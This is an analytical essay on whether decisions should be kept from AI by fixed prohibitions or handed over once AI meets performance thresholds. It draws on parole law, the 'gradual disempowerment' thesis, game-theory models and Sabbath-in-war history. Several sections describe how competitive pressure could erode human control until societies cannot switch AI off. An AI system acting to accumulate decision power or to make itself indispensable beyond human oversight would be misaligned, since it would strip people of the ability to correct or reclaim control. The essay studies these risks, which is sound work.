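# Fixed prohibitions and performance thresholds for delegating decisions to AI under competitive pressure

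## The question: may a decision be handed over once a machine makes it better?

Laws, professional codes and religious traditions differ over whether people may leave a decision to a machine. Some forbid it for a whole class of decisions, however well the machine performs, while others allow it once the machine does at least as well as people. Both approaches keep the decision with people while machines are poor at a task, but they diverge as machines improve. This matters in practice wherever a firm, an army or a state can gain on its rivals by leaving more decisions to artificial intelligence (AI).

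A parole board, for example, decides whether to release a prisoner under supervision before the sentence ends. Much of its task is forecasting whether the prisoner will offend again, and American boards have consulted statistical forecasts of this since the 1920s.

### Parole under two rules

Virginia has taken the stricter approach. A section of the Code of Virginia, *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025), reserves every decision on pre-trial release, prosecution, sentencing, probation and parole for the judicial officer or other person in charge of it. An AI tool may still offer a recommendation or prediction, which people may challenge in any way the law permits. The tool is advising when a parole board member weighs its risk estimate, but the decision has been delegated if the tool's output settles whether the prisoner goes free. Virginia's section is a fixed line, also called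 a bright-line rule, because it forbids delegating a class of decisions however well the machine performs.

A legislature could instead set a performance threshold, under which the machine decides once someone has shown that it errs no more often than the parole board. Evidence from New York suggests that a machine might pass. In *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions*, Laqueur and Copus (2022) trained a model on 4,168 men who left New York prisons on parole between 2012 and 2015. The model used 91 variables, such as age, sentence and arrest history, to predict whether each man would be arrested within three years. They then ranked prisoners by predicted risk and estimated that the board could have more than doubled its release rate by releasing the lowest-risk prisoners first, with no rise in arrests, either overall or for violent felonies.

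Nobody knows what a prisoner would have done on parole if the board refused it, so Laqueur and Copus checked the model against 6,784 men whom the board had turned down and who were released later, when their sentences expired. The model predicted their arrests accurately overall but slightly underestimated arrests for violent crimes. The main result also held when Laqueur and Copus assumed that refused prisoners were twice as risky as the model predicted.

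Even so, they do not propose letting their model make decisions. A New York board may weigh retribution and other aims besides risk, but the model measures only risk. Algorithms also don't always predict better than people. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, finds that human predictions are sometimes as good as the algorithm's and sometimes worse. It also describes a bail tool that made more errors than the judges did, by being needlessly harsh.

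Anyone applying a threshold must first say what counts as an error. Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, separated decisions under clear standards, such as picking a winning horse, from decisions under fuzzy ones, such as choosing a career. A record of correct and incorrect picks can establish competence at picking horses, but there is no such record for career choices, so one has to examine the reasons for them. Parole decisions involve both kinds of standard, since records show whether a parolee was rearrested but not whether he had served long enough for his crime.

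Louisiana delegated without adopting either rule. Under a 2024 law, the parole board can consider only prisoners whom a computerised system scores as low-risk, though it can still refuse them parole. ProPublica's *An algorithm deemed this nearly blind 70-year-old prisoner a ‘moderate risk.’* (2025) described one man who lost his eligibility this way. ProPublica later reported that the score takes no account of prisoners' efforts to rehabilitate themselves and was never intended for individual parole decisions. The Louisiana Board of Pardons and Committee on Parole's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) confirms that some prisoners are ineligible because of their score, including some whom the law will release early anyway for good behaviour. A performance threshold would have restrained Louisiana by requiring somebody to show that the score did better than the board.

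Rules of both kinds can also weaken without being repealed. An exception is a case that the people entitled to interpret or change a rule openly remove from it. Virginia's legislature, for example, might exclude minor parole violations from its section. A workaround obeys the rule's wording but produces the result its makers meant to prevent. A board could, for instance, schedule hearings only for prisoners with low scores, so that a person decides every case the board hears and the tool decides the rest. Nominal review is human approval that the rule requires but that almost never changes the machine's output. Virginia's wording leaves some room for it, because one sentence requires the person in charge to make the decision but the next requires only a human's "involvement", which a board member could provide by signing every recommendation.

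### What a fixed line may protect

The dispute is older than modern AI. Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, accepted in 1976 that computers could make judicial decisions but argued that people ought not to give them such tasks. David Berry's *Judging Computation* (2024) quotes his concession that some of those decisions might be correct, though on grounds "no human being should be willing to accept". Three years later, Moor took the other side, arguing that how well a computer decides is an empirical matter and that its performance is the main evidence. The two were partly addressing different questions, because a ban on delegation can have at least three purposes.

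The most obvious purpose of a fixed prohibition is to get good decisions. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), a study of bail judges, sets out the case for individual judgment where relevant facts, including moral ones, never reach the data used to train an algorithm. At one Louisiana hearing, a mother asked the board to free the son who had punched her, because she needed his help at home, and an assistant police chief vouched for him. A risk score includes no such information. But if the prohibition's only purpose is to get good decisions, it is only a guess about what machines can do at a certain date. A performance threshold would then work better, because it keeps the decision with people only as long as they decide better.

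A fixed line may also keep a person answerable for the decision. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) traces judges' legitimacy to their accountability, since legal principles bind them, the losing side can appeal, and they can face consequences for misconduct or gross error. Lowering a machine's error rate does not make it accountable in these ways. The officials who adopted the machine could still answer for it, and *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) points out that people can often correct a fault in an algorithm once they find it, where they could not correct a human. But American law, as the same paper observes, limits government agencies even where they are more expert than Congress and the courts, so greater expertise does not by itself give them the right to decide.

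Finally, a fixed prohibition may protect human influence over institutions. Delegating a single parole decision hardly affects that influence, but a whole penal system without board members, probation officers or judges would reduce it a good deal, because nobody inside could refuse an order or resign over one. Moor distinguished the ability to make decisions from the power to make them, and warned that "to delegate decision making power is to delegate control." A related distinction is between formal authority, the recognised right to make a decision, and real authority, effective control over the outcome. Real authority tends to pass to whoever has the better information. A board that signs whatever the tool recommends still has formal authority but little real authority.

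Better performance resolves the worry about quality, but it does not settle who is responsible for the decision. It may also worsen people's loss of influence, since an institution has less reason to keep people involved as its machines improve.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extended the worry about influence from single institutions to society as a whole. The title refers to the slow loss of human influence over institutions as AI replaces the people in them, without any sudden takeover. They argue that institutions have served people tolerably well partly because they could not run without people's work, consent and judgment. Voters and consumers steer institutions deliberately, but people also steer them without trying, because firms need workers and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. Kulveit and colleagues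 think this unintended influence is easy to underrate because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

People influence what the economy produces through their wages. Labour has earned about 60% of US national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of that output, so producers cater to people who work. If AI does the work, people will lose some of that income and the influence it gives them. Companies that insist on close human oversight would also fall behind companies that do not. This is an example of competitive pressure, which is the loss of money, security or members suffered by anyone who keeps a restriction while rivals drop it.

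Culture has had a different safeguard because ideas needed people to carry them. A creed that ruined its believers tended to disappear as their communities lost out to others. AI systems that write, recommend and converse could keep such a creed going without many believers.

Kulveit and colleagues point to governments that live on oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens because they do not need their taxes. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would be in much the same position. If it had also automated its police, it would no longer depend on officers who might refuse an order.

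Each of these changes speeds the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, which makes further replacement easier. Attempts to fix the problem can also backfire. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, people who used to fund the state come to depend on its payments, and the state gains leverage over them just as it needs them less. People may stay comfortable but lose their political influence, or in the extreme case be unable to secure basic necessities.

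This could happen even if no AI system seeks power and no single replacement is a mistake. Officials who apply a performance threshold to one decision at a time could approve every replacement.

Kulveit and colleagues propose four kinds of remedy. The first is measurement, for example of the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make. The second is limiting AI's influence through compulsory human oversight, taxes on AI revenue and social norms. The third is strengthening people's influence with faster democratic procedures and AI delegates that argue for individuals' interests. The fourth is basic research on keeping whole societies, rather than single AI systems, in line with what people want. Fixed prohibitions belong to the second group, which the paper expects to "serve mostly as stopgaps". The more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around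 it, and a country that adopts one alone may fall behind countries whose people have already lost their influence. The paper states that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

### Objections to the thesis

The most serious objection is that some humans would probably keep power. Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) grants that human labour may lose its value, but argues that income would then flow to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems are not misaligned, meaning that they do not pursue aims their makers never intended, the heads of the leading states and AI companies would get truthful warnings, and because these leaders are few, they could agree to stop. Davidson therefore expects extreme concentration of power in a few human hands. He guesses that all humans losing power even though alignment is solved is ten times less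 likely than either that concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

One reply is that people at the top, like those below them, can keep formal authority after losing real authority. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who still pass laws but depend on AI advice about which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means. Britain still collects taxes in the name of a king who does not set them, although English kings lost that power through civil war and revolution, so their case is weak evidence that rulers can lose control without noticing. Ownership does not guarantee power either. England's landed aristocracy entered the industrial revolution rich and lost power to entrepreneurs. Davidson may well be right about the fate of a small elite, but his objection is little comfort to everyone else, since most people lose their influence anyway in the outcome he expects.

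Davidson also doubts that a handover is bad in itself, arguing that people are selfish and often incompetent and that refusing to give control to well-aligned AI "could be a grave mistake". This view is at issue again in the 2026 dispute over handing decisions to superintelligent AI. By contrast, *When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) argues that even an AI that acted in everyone's best interests would place humanity under a conservatorship, the legal arrangement in which a guardian decides for someone who cannot, and that people would gradually lose the skill of deciding. But Krook assumes from the outset that no benefit can make up for lost autonomy, which a low-risk prisoner repeatedly turned down by a human parole board might dispute.

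*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) offers a more usable test. Delegation alone does not disempower people who keep effective decision rights, can replace the machine and have institutions able to revise the arrangement. By that standard, a state could remain in charge while a machine decided parole cases, provided the state could take back the power to decide them. That would be hard if it had trained no parole board members for twenty years.

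A different criticism comes from sociology. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects that the thesis counts only the feedback that makes matters worse and describes a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition, whereas people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. Kulveit and colleagues considered whether people would notice and coordinate, but argued that pressure in one sphere would undermine resistance in the others. That is a claim about how resistance usually fares, so historical evidence is relevant to it.

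The successes and failures of religious traditions are evidence of what makes fixed prohibitions last. Some traditions have kept burdensome prohibitions for centuries among neighbours who did not share them, and a recent papal rule against leaving lethal decisions to machines applies directly to AI.

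## How competition wears down each kind of rule

Under competitive pressure, rivals break a fixed prohibition when each of them gains by breaking it, even if they all end up worse off. They can comply fully with a performance threshold and still hand over every decision it covers, because the machines keep improving. Two small models with invented numbers illustrate both processes and show when a fixed prohibition is worth keeping.

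### Private gains and a shared loss

Suppose ten rival firms are choosing whether to delegate the same kind of decision to AI. A firm that delegates gains 2, but it also reduces human influence, a loss of 3 that all ten firms share equally. Its own share of the loss is only 0.3, so its net gain is 1.7.

Each of the ten gains 1.7 by delegating, whatever the other nine do. If none of the others has delegated, delegating raises its payoff from 0 to 1.7. If all of them have, delegating raises it from −2.7 to −1. All ten therefore delegate and end up at −1, though they would have stayed at 0 if none had delegated.

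A fixed line prevents this only if a firm expects to lose more than 1.7 by crossing it. The expected loss is the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it, so if inspectors catch half of all breaches, the fine has to exceed 3.4. Lost customers or expulsion from a community could serve as the penalty instead of a fine.

A prohibition that binds only some rivals can leave those firms worse off than no prohibition at all. If six firms follow it while four delegate, the six end up at −1.2, below the −1 they would have had if all ten delegated. Firms that refrain are better off only if at least seven of the ten do so.

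If the gain from delegating rises to 4, the expected penalty must exceed 3.7 to maintain the old line. But ten firms that all delegate now finish at +1, so enforcing that line more harshly would make everyone poorer. The line is worth keeping only if the loss of influence has also grown. For example, if each delegation now causes a loss of 5, all ten firms are back at −1.

A firm is tempted to delegate whenever its gain exceeds its own share of the loss, but delegation harms the group only while the gain is smaller than the whole loss. If the whole loss is 3 and the firm's share is 0.3, a fixed prohibition is useful for gains between 0.3 and 3. Defenders of the prohibition therefore have to argue that the loss of influence is large and grows in step with what machines can do. Krook's view that no benefit makes up for lost autonomy amounts to treating the loss as larger than any possible gain.

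The gain also has to be a gain for the group as a whole. Kulveit and colleagues point out that employers must pay payroll contributions and minimum wages and meet safety standards for people, but face few equivalent costs for AI systems. Part of a firm's gain of 2 may therefore be money the state no longer collects, and another part may come from customers taken from the other nine firms. If the whole gain came at rivals' expense, ten firms that all delegated would finish at −3, and doubling the gain to 4 would not help them. An arms race is close to this case, because a faster army gains mostly at the expense of a slower one.

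### A threshold's built-in end

Suppose people make the right decision on a task 85% of the time, while AI does so 70% of the time and improves by 5 percentage points a year. Under a rule that lets AI decide once it does as well as people, the decision passes to AI after three years, when it reaches 85%.

If people also lose 2.5 points a year through lack of practice, they and the machine both score 80 after two years. The handover then happens a year earlier, and the machine qualifies with a score that would have been too low at the start. By year ten people score only 60, so a government that wanted to take the decision back would have nobody fit to make it.

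People might lose skills even before a machine takes over their work. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to stop investing in abilities they think AI will soon replace, which makes the replacement more likely. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on AI and national security, expect people to lose the skills they would need to take back command. Neither source gives a measured rate of skill loss, so the 2.5 points are only an illustration.

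A careful regulator could compare the machine with the 85 that people scored before it arrived, which would delay the handover until year three. Requiring the machine to beat that score by ten points would delay it until year five. Tasks at which people are better would also pass to machines later. But as long as AI keeps improving, a threshold determines the order of the handovers without preventing any of them. Only a halt in AI's progress could prevent them, and even that might not be enough. A machine stuck at 80 would never qualify while people scored 85, but it would if their scores fell to 80.

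An accuracy test also doesn't account for the shared loss in the first model. But a threshold has one advantage under competition. A firm that expects to delegate lawfully in year three has less reason to cheat in year two than a firm facing a permanent ban.

### Why a crude line may outlast a finer rule

Rivals who don't trust each other need a limit that each expects the others to recognise. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, called such a limit a focal point. People who can't communicate may still coordinate on an answer because it stands out. *Insights from ‘The Strategy of Conflict’*, a reader's summary, adds that focal points also matter when people can talk, such as when two people bargain over a pie. Half each is an obvious place to stop, but someone who proposes 55% has no good answer to a demand for 56%. Similarly, "no machine decides" stands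 out as a limit in a way that "no machine decides unless it errs in fewer than 4% of cases" does not, since a rival can always argue for 5%.

Focal limits have held even between armies at war. *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* quotes Schelling's account of Korea, where the United States did not use nuclear weapons or bomb across the Yalu river into China, and its enemies left American bases in Japan alone. Each side could see at once whether the other had kept to these limits. But an outsider cannot easily see whether an officer or a program chose a target, so a ban on delegation is harder to police than its wording suggests. A ban on having the machine would be easier to check, but officers would lose its advice.

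Legal theorists have compared crude and fine rules more generally. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, treats a rule as an entrenched generalisation, which people follow even where it gives the wrong result. A minimum driving age of sixteen excludes some responsible fifteen-year-olds and admits some reckless older drivers. An official who follows the rule applies it to them anyway, while one who decides case by case drops it whenever it conflicts with its purpose. Schauer also describes an intermediate approach, in which the official may depart from the rule but must count the value of having a rule as a reason to follow it.

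A fixed prohibition on delegation stays in place even when evidence shows that the machine does well, while a threshold allows delegation based on that evidence. This difference affects who holds power. In Schauer's example, a police officer who tickets everyone driving above 55 miles an hour has less to decide than one whose orders are to "ensure safe driving". Under a threshold, someone has to design the test and choose which people the machine is compared with. If that person works for the machine's developer, the threshold may restrain very little.

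Prohibitions and thresholds also differ in cost. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguished rules, whose content lawmakers settle before people act, from standards, whose content a judge or official settles afterwards. Rules usually cost more to write, but standards cost more to interpret and apply, and people are more likely to comply when they can cheaply work out what the law requires. A threshold can take either form. "At most four errors per hundred on a named test" is a rule, and "as reliable as a competent professional" is a standard. Either way, someone has to test each new version of the AI system, whereas a legislature can write a prohibition once.

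Middle positions can collapse simply because they are burdensome to administer. Volokh recalls in *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes* that the US Supreme Court came within one vote of abandoning the obscenity exception to free speech, partly because the test for obscenity seemed hard to apply.

*The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) defines a slippery slope as any case in which one decision makes it more likely that other people will later take a further one. A sound distinction between the two decisions protects against this only if other voters, judges and legislators are likely to draw it. One mechanism is inattention. People with little time for politics may ignore each of five small changes, even though they would have fought a single large one.

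Each approved delegation could also leave fewer people with a personal stake in opposing the next. In Volokh's example, half of voters own guns, and 80% of owners and 25% of non-owners oppose a handgun ban, so 52.5% of all voters oppose it. A law that makes guns harder to buy gradually reduces owners to 40% of voters. Opposition falls to 47% and the ban can pass, although neither group has changed its views. Probation officers, claims assessors and others who decide things for a living could shrink as a voting bloc in the same way.

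Volokh presents these as risks to assess case by case. He lists six routes by which gun registration might lead to confiscation and finds only two fairly plausible.

### The case for flexibility

A fixed prohibition on delegating decisions to AI does more harm as the machines improve, and in parole the people harmed are low-risk prisoners. Fear of a slippery slope can also do harm, because voters may reject a useful first step to avoid a second that might never come.

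People may also stop respecting a rule once they see it as a rough estimate. *The Deceptive Nature of Rules* gives the example of a driver who understands that a traffic rule only approximates safe driving, and so has good reason to judge each situation individually. This brings back the errors that the rule was meant to prevent. Doctors or judges who watch a machine outperform them may come to see a ban on delegation the same way.

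Volokh suggests setting a firm limit and allowing freedom within it. For instance, a constitutional right to own guns can make voters more willing to accept mild gun controls, because they no longer fear that confiscation will follow. A dependable ban on machine decisions might likewise make people more willing to accept machine advice.

An economic model in *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) gives this combination a more exact basis. It describes a person who plans to save but expects to be tempted to spend. The person divides a fixed income between spending now, c, and saving, k. Spending is more valuable when the person's need, θ, is greater, and nobody else can observe that need. In advance, the person wants to maximise θU(c) + W(k), where U and W are the satisfaction from spending and from saving. At the moment of choice, temptation lowers the weight on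 saving to β, a number below 1, and the person maximises θU(c) + βW(k) instead. The problem is to choose which options to remove beforehand so that temptation is limited but the person can still meet a real need.

Amador and colleagues proved that if needs have an upper limit, the best solution always includes a minimum level of saving. Suppose a person's need, θ, can't exceed 1.5 and the temptation parameter, β, is 0.8. A tempted person spends like an untempted one whose need is θ divided by 0.8, so anyone with a need above 1.2 wants to spend more than even the greatest possible need would justify. Letting people choose has no value at that end of the range, so the minimum removes the choice. The best minimum starts to bind at a need somewhat below 1.2, and it rises as temptation grows. With only two possible levels of need and strong enough temptation, the best solution leaves no choice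 at all.

Complete discretion above the minimum is best only if needs are distributed so that F(θ) + (1 − β)θf(θ) does not fall as θ rises towards the point where the minimum binds. Here F(θ) is the share of people whose need is θ or less, and f(θ) is the density of people at θ. Many common distributions meet this condition. When one does not, a more complicated scheme does better, such as one that also removes some options in the middle.

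The same mathematics applies to goods that benefit other people. Homeowners who keep their houses attractive also please their neighbours, but they count only part of that benefit, so the best rule sets a minimum standard. Human control over decisions resembles such a good in the ten-firm model, because each firm ignores nine-tenths of the harm it causes by giving up control. On that reading, the result supports reserving a core of decisions for people and letting firms choose how much more human control to keep.

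How far this carries over depends mainly on who can observe what. Amador and colleagues assume that only the person choosing knows how great the need is. If outsiders could verify the need, they could base a rule on it and avoid the problem. A performance threshold is a rule of that kind. The argument for a fixed minimum is therefore strongest where only a firm knows how well its system works. It is weaker where independent testers can find out, although they would have to measure the loss of human influence as well as the machine's accuracy.

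The model also excludes taxes and payments, an assumption that Amador and colleagues concede is less natural for harms such as pollution. In the ten-firm example, a tax of 2.7 on each delegation would make a firm bear the full loss of 3. Firms would then refrain when the gain was 2 and delegate when it was 4, without anyone having to revise the rule. Setting such a tax requires putting a price on lost influence, which is much harder than measuring pollution.

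Finally, the original model assumes perfect enforcement. Halac and Yared (2022), in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Limited Enforcement*, dropped that assumption for governments tempted to overspend. They found that, under a similar condition on the distribution of needs, the best rule is still a limit, with the harshest available penalty for any breach. When penalties are too weak to enforce the ideal limit, society has to set a looser one and may do best to accept breaches in rare emergencies. Enforcement is often weak in practice. Ninety-two countries had fiscal rules in 2015, up from seven in 1990, but governments keep to their limits only about half the time. After Chile's government broke its rule in 2009, the next administration also ignored it.

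Halac and Yared also found that the limit should be looser when society expects greater needs. This is an argument against a fixed line if the benefits of delegating to AI keep growing, unless the harm grows too. In the original model, needs also vary independently from one period to the next, whereas an advance in AI usually lasts. Halac and Yared studied lasting shocks in an earlier paper, from 2014, but neither paper was written to address the more specific case of steady improvement in one direction.

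### Six ways for a rule to fail

Competition can make a rule ineffective in at least six ways, most of which look different for a fixed line and a threshold.

| Way of failing | Fixed line | Performance threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal | Lawmakers abolish the prohibition as the gain they forgo grows. | Lawmakers stop requiring proof. |
| Exception | Interpreters permit a growing list of cases. | Regulators excuse some systems from testing. |
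| Workaround | A machine sorts the cases so that few reach a person. | A developer tunes its system to the test or compares it with weak human decision-makers. |
| Nominal review | People sign whatever the machine recommends. | A firm calls an untested system advisory, and people sign its output. |
| Members leaving | People move to a community, employer or country without the prohibition. | People move to places that do not make them wait for proof. |
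| Defeat by rivals | Rivals who delegate outcompete or conquer those who refuse. | Rivals who skip the tests win before the machine qualifies. |

An exception can also keep a rule effective. In the ten-firm model, an expected penalty of 2 stops firms from delegating decisions where the gain is 2, but not where it is 4. Openly exempting the second group would leave a narrower rule that firms still have reason to obey. Workarounds and nominal review are harder to judge because they make the rule ineffective while it still appears to be in force.

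Under the heading "Erosion of Control", Hendrycks and colleagues argue that people who refuse to let AI guide their decisions will be outpaced by competitors who do, and that defeat or the fear of it will lead people to delegate. They expect control to pass to AI through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", beginning with emails and administrative tasks and later extending to departments and supply chains. Because these systems will work at a speed that only more AI can match, dependence on them will grow until a society cannot switch them off, just as it cannot switch off its power grid. Governments face the same pressure in defence, because a modern force without AI would lose to one that had it.

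Voluntary pauses seem unlikely to work. Armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger a pause, and without a way to verify compliance, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

The paper supports this forecast with reasoning and analogy. It does not examine any institution that refused a technology, whether it lost or survived. If the argument is right, it also weakens the case for thresholds, since a firm that waits for proof would lose to one that does not.

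Hendrycks and colleagues do propose a penalty of their own. They want states to deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. The threat might work against a few large data centres that satellites can see, but it seems very unlikely to stop thousands of offices from replacing their managers with AI one at a time. They also advise states to adopt AI weapons and to bring AI carefully into military command, which would add to the pressure on any state that refused. That pressure should be strongest in war, because an enemy who knows what a state will not do can plan an attack around it.

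## The Sabbath in war: a fixed rule that enemies exploited

Ancient Jewish history provides an early example of an enemy planning around a fixed prohibition. Jewish law forbids work on the Sabbath, which runs from Friday evening to Saturday night. In the second century BCE, some Jews thought the law also forbade fighting, even in self-defence.

### The deaths in the caves

In about 167 BCE Antiochus IV, the Greek king who ruled Judea from Syria, ordered Jews to give up their religious laws. USCCB's *1 Maccabees*, a translation published by the American Catholic bishops' conference, describes the revolt that followed. A priest named Mattathias killed a Jew who was about to make the sacrifice the king demanded, killed the king's messenger, and fled to the mountains with his sons. Other Jews took their families and animals to hiding places in the wilderness. Soldiers found one group and attacked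 it on the Sabbath. The people inside refused to profane the day by coming out. They also refused to throw stones or block the entrances, and about a thousand of them died.

Mattathias and his companions mourned them, but concluded that if everyone did the same, their enemies would "soon destroy us from the earth". So they decided, "Let us fight against anyone who attacks us on the sabbath." The Hasideans, warriors known for their devotion to the law, then joined them, so at least some strict Jews could accept the change.

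Mattathias made a narrow change. He allowed his followers to fight back against an attacker on the Sabbath, but not to raid, march or build, and he did not permit anyone to obey the king. The Book of Jubilees, a Jewish work from earlier in the same century, gives the strict alternative. Sharon (2017), in *An Ancient Precedent for the Yom Kippur War?*, quotes its list of Sabbath offences that deserve death, which includes making war, ploughing, lighting a fire and riding an animal.

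Historians disagree about whether Mattathias's ruling was new. Bar-Kochva, Weiss and Scolnic have argued that Judeans must have faced the problem in earlier wars. Borchardt (2015), in *Sabbath Observance, Sabbath Innovation*, replies that the decision was an innovation, as 1 Maccabees presents it, and that few surviving Judean legal writings would have supported it. The Jewish historian Josephus, who wrote in the first century CE, also treated the decision as the origin of the practice. In the passage published as *Mattathias’s Uprising according to Josephus*, he adds that the rule "continues among us to this day". But Josephus took the story mainly from 1 Maccabees, so he is not an independent witness.

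The book is obviously biased. Intertextual Bible, a website that compares ancient texts, dates it to about 100 BCE, when Mattathias's descendants, the Hasmoneans, ruled Judea. The book's author credits the family with saving the law and had good reason to attribute a useful ruling to its founder. If the ruling was older, the people in the caves were stricter than most Jews, and Mattathias changed less than the book suggests.

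### Pompey's earthworks

A century later, the Roman general Pompey intervened in a fight for the throne between two Hasmonean brothers, Hyrcanus and Aristobulus. According to Posen Library's *Pompey's Conquest and Appointment of Hyrcanus II*, Hyrcanus's supporters opened Jerusalem's gates to Pompey in 63 BCE, while Aristobulus's men occupied the Temple and held out for three months. To bring his siege engines up to the Temple, Pompey had to fill a ditch that the Greek geographer Strabo described as 60 feet deep and 250 feet wide.

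Josephus explains in *How Pompey When the Citizens of Jerusalem Shut Their Gates Against Him*, a chapter of his *Jewish Antiquities*, that Jewish law allowed Jerusalem's defenders to resist an assault on the Sabbath, but not to interfere with an enemy who was doing anything else. The Romans therefore didn't fight or throw missiles on Sabbaths. They raised their earth bank and moved their engines forward, ready to attack the next day. Josephus thought that they could never have finished the bank otherwise. In his earlier account, *The Wars of the Jews, 1.141–1.158*, Pompey orders his soldiers not to fight on those days, when even one Roman missile might have given the defenders the right to respond.

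Mattathias's exception applied only if the enemy attacked, so the enemy could decide whether it applied. His situation in the wilderness did not expose this weakness, but Pompey exploited it by not attacking on the Sabbath until his siege engines were in place. Josephus reports that twelve thousand Jews then died, and Judea had to pay tribute to Rome.

Josephus's account should be read with some caution, because he wrote more than a century after the siege and wanted readers to admire Jewish piety. His description of priests who kept sacrificing while soldiers cut them down makes that aim clear. Strabo, who lived much closer to the event, also wrote that Pompey took advantage of a day of rest, but in his version Pompey filled the ditch first and then waited for a fast day to seize the Temple. Sharon finds no other record of Jews who allowed self-defence on the Sabbath but not attacks on siege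 works. He accepts Josephus's testimony anyway, because that position fits Mattathias's wording and falls between the two extremes known from other texts.

The Sabbath rule was also only one cause of the defeat. Pompey had Jewish allies inside the city, and Josephus blamed the brothers' quarrel for the loss of Judea's liberty. The Sabbath rule probably made the siege easier for Pompey, but nobody can say whether the Temple would have held without the rule.

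It is also unclear how many Jews had accepted Mattathias's ruling. Several ancient writers describe little or no resistance to the final assault. Mosaic's *The Maccabees and Fighting Wars on Shabbat* (2016) reports one explanation, that the defenders, like the Sadducees and similar sects, refused to fight on the Sabbath at all. Sharon doubts that men defending a Hasmonean king's cause would have ignored the ruling of the dynasty's founder. He suggests that the assault came on Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the year, when the defenders would have been weak from fasting and even more reluctant to fight. Many scholars reject that date.

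Jews still disagreed about fighting on the Sabbath during their revolt against Rome in 66–73/74 CE, more than two centuries after Mattathias. Bourgel (2025) argues that they interpreted Mattathias's ruling in different ways, and that saving life was central to their decisions but not the only consideration.

### How the rabbis closed the gap

The Babylonian Talmud, a collection of rabbinic law and debate from about 450–550 CE, contains another story of enemies who studied the rules. In the translation on Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts, men returning from a rescue on the Sabbath used to leave their weapons in the house nearest the town wall, to avoid carrying them further than necessary. Once, their enemies noticed and chased them. The men crowded into the house to fetch their weapons, the enemy followed, and in the crush the defenders killed more of their own men than the enemy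 did. The rabbis then ruled that rescuers should take their weapons home.

The same passage distinguishes sieges by what the besiegers want. The townspeople may not break the Sabbath to fight besiegers who have come for money, but they may go out armed against those who have come to kill. In a border town they may go out even if the raiders only want straw and hay, because losing the town would expose the country behind it. Under this rule the defenders of the Temple could have attacked Pompey's earthworks, since his purpose was clear even on days when his soldiers threw nothing.

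Later authorities left enemies even less room to exploit the rule. Sefaria's *Shleimus Haaretz v'ham* includes a ruling from the *Shulchan Aruch*, the standard sixteenth-century code of Jewish law, that treats besiegers who give no reason for coming as if they had come to kill. A gloss by Moses Isserles adds that a border town may act before raiders arrive.

These rulings rest on a more general principle, that saving a life overrides the Sabbath. The rabbis agreed on the principle but not on its source, and Hadran's *Yoma 85* sets out their competing proofs. One rabbi argued that since circumcision is allowed on the Sabbath and concerns only one part of the body, saving the whole body must be allowed too. Another reasoned that a person should break one Sabbath to save someone who can then live to keep many. The second argument is close to Mattathias's argument that a law cannot survive if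 everyone who keeps it is dead.

In the Talmud, a rabbi named Samuel cites Leviticus 18:5, which tells people to live by God's laws, and infers that they should not die by them. Another rabbi, Rava, judged this the only proof without a flaw, because the others covered only certain danger and Samuel's also covered doubtful danger. If a building collapses, people may dig on the Sabbath even if they don't know whether anyone is underneath or still alive. Mattathias's wording had left out doubtful dangers, such as an earth bank that might let an army in next week.

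*Sanhedrin 74* limits the exception. It reports that a meeting of rabbis at Lydda decided by majority vote that a person may break any law to avoid being killed, except the laws against idolatry, incest and murder. But if a government has decreed that Jews must break their law, or if the act would take place in front of ten Jews, a Jew must die rather than give up even a minor custom, such as how he ties his shoes. Rava applied this to a Jew whom a gentile threatens to kill unless he cuts grass on the Sabbath and throws it in the river. Nobody gains from the grass, so the order can only be meant to make the Jew break the law, and he must refuse.

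Antiochus had issued that kind of decree. By this later standard the people in the caves were right not to come out, although they could have thrown stones. The distinction also makes strategic sense. Antiochus wanted Jews to abandon the Sabbath, so giving way would have rewarded him, whereas Pompey had no wish to change their religion and benefited when they kept it strictly.

### From defence to attack

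The rabbis also allowed some offensive war on the Sabbath. Tractate Shabbat (Sefaria translation) forbids an army to begin besieging a gentile city less than three days before the Sabbath, but lets it continue a siege that has already begun. The rabbi Shammai based the permission to continue on Deuteronomy 20:20, which allows a siege "until it falls". Yeshivat Har Etzion's *War on Shabbat*, a lesson from an Israeli religious college, explains that the three-day limit applied only to optional wars, such as wars to expand territory. The Jerusalem Talmud, a separate collection, allowed an obligatory war to start on the Sabbath itself, and Maimonides later counted wars of defence as obligatory.

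For centuries this rule had no practical use. Joseph Karo, who wrote the *Shulchan Aruch*, felt he had to explain why an earlier code mentioned it, since Jews no longer besieged anybody. The rule became important again when Israel acquired an army. Shlomo Goren, a rabbi who wrote extensively on military law, argued that "until it falls" was a permission separate from saving life, so soldiers could do whatever victory required even without immediate danger. Moshe Tzvi Neriya, another rabbi, reached nearly the same practical result by arguing that any pause in a war might let the enemy regroup, so continuing to fight was a way of saving life under uncertainty. The college's lesson concludes that soldiers at the front and in the rear may do anything necessary to win.

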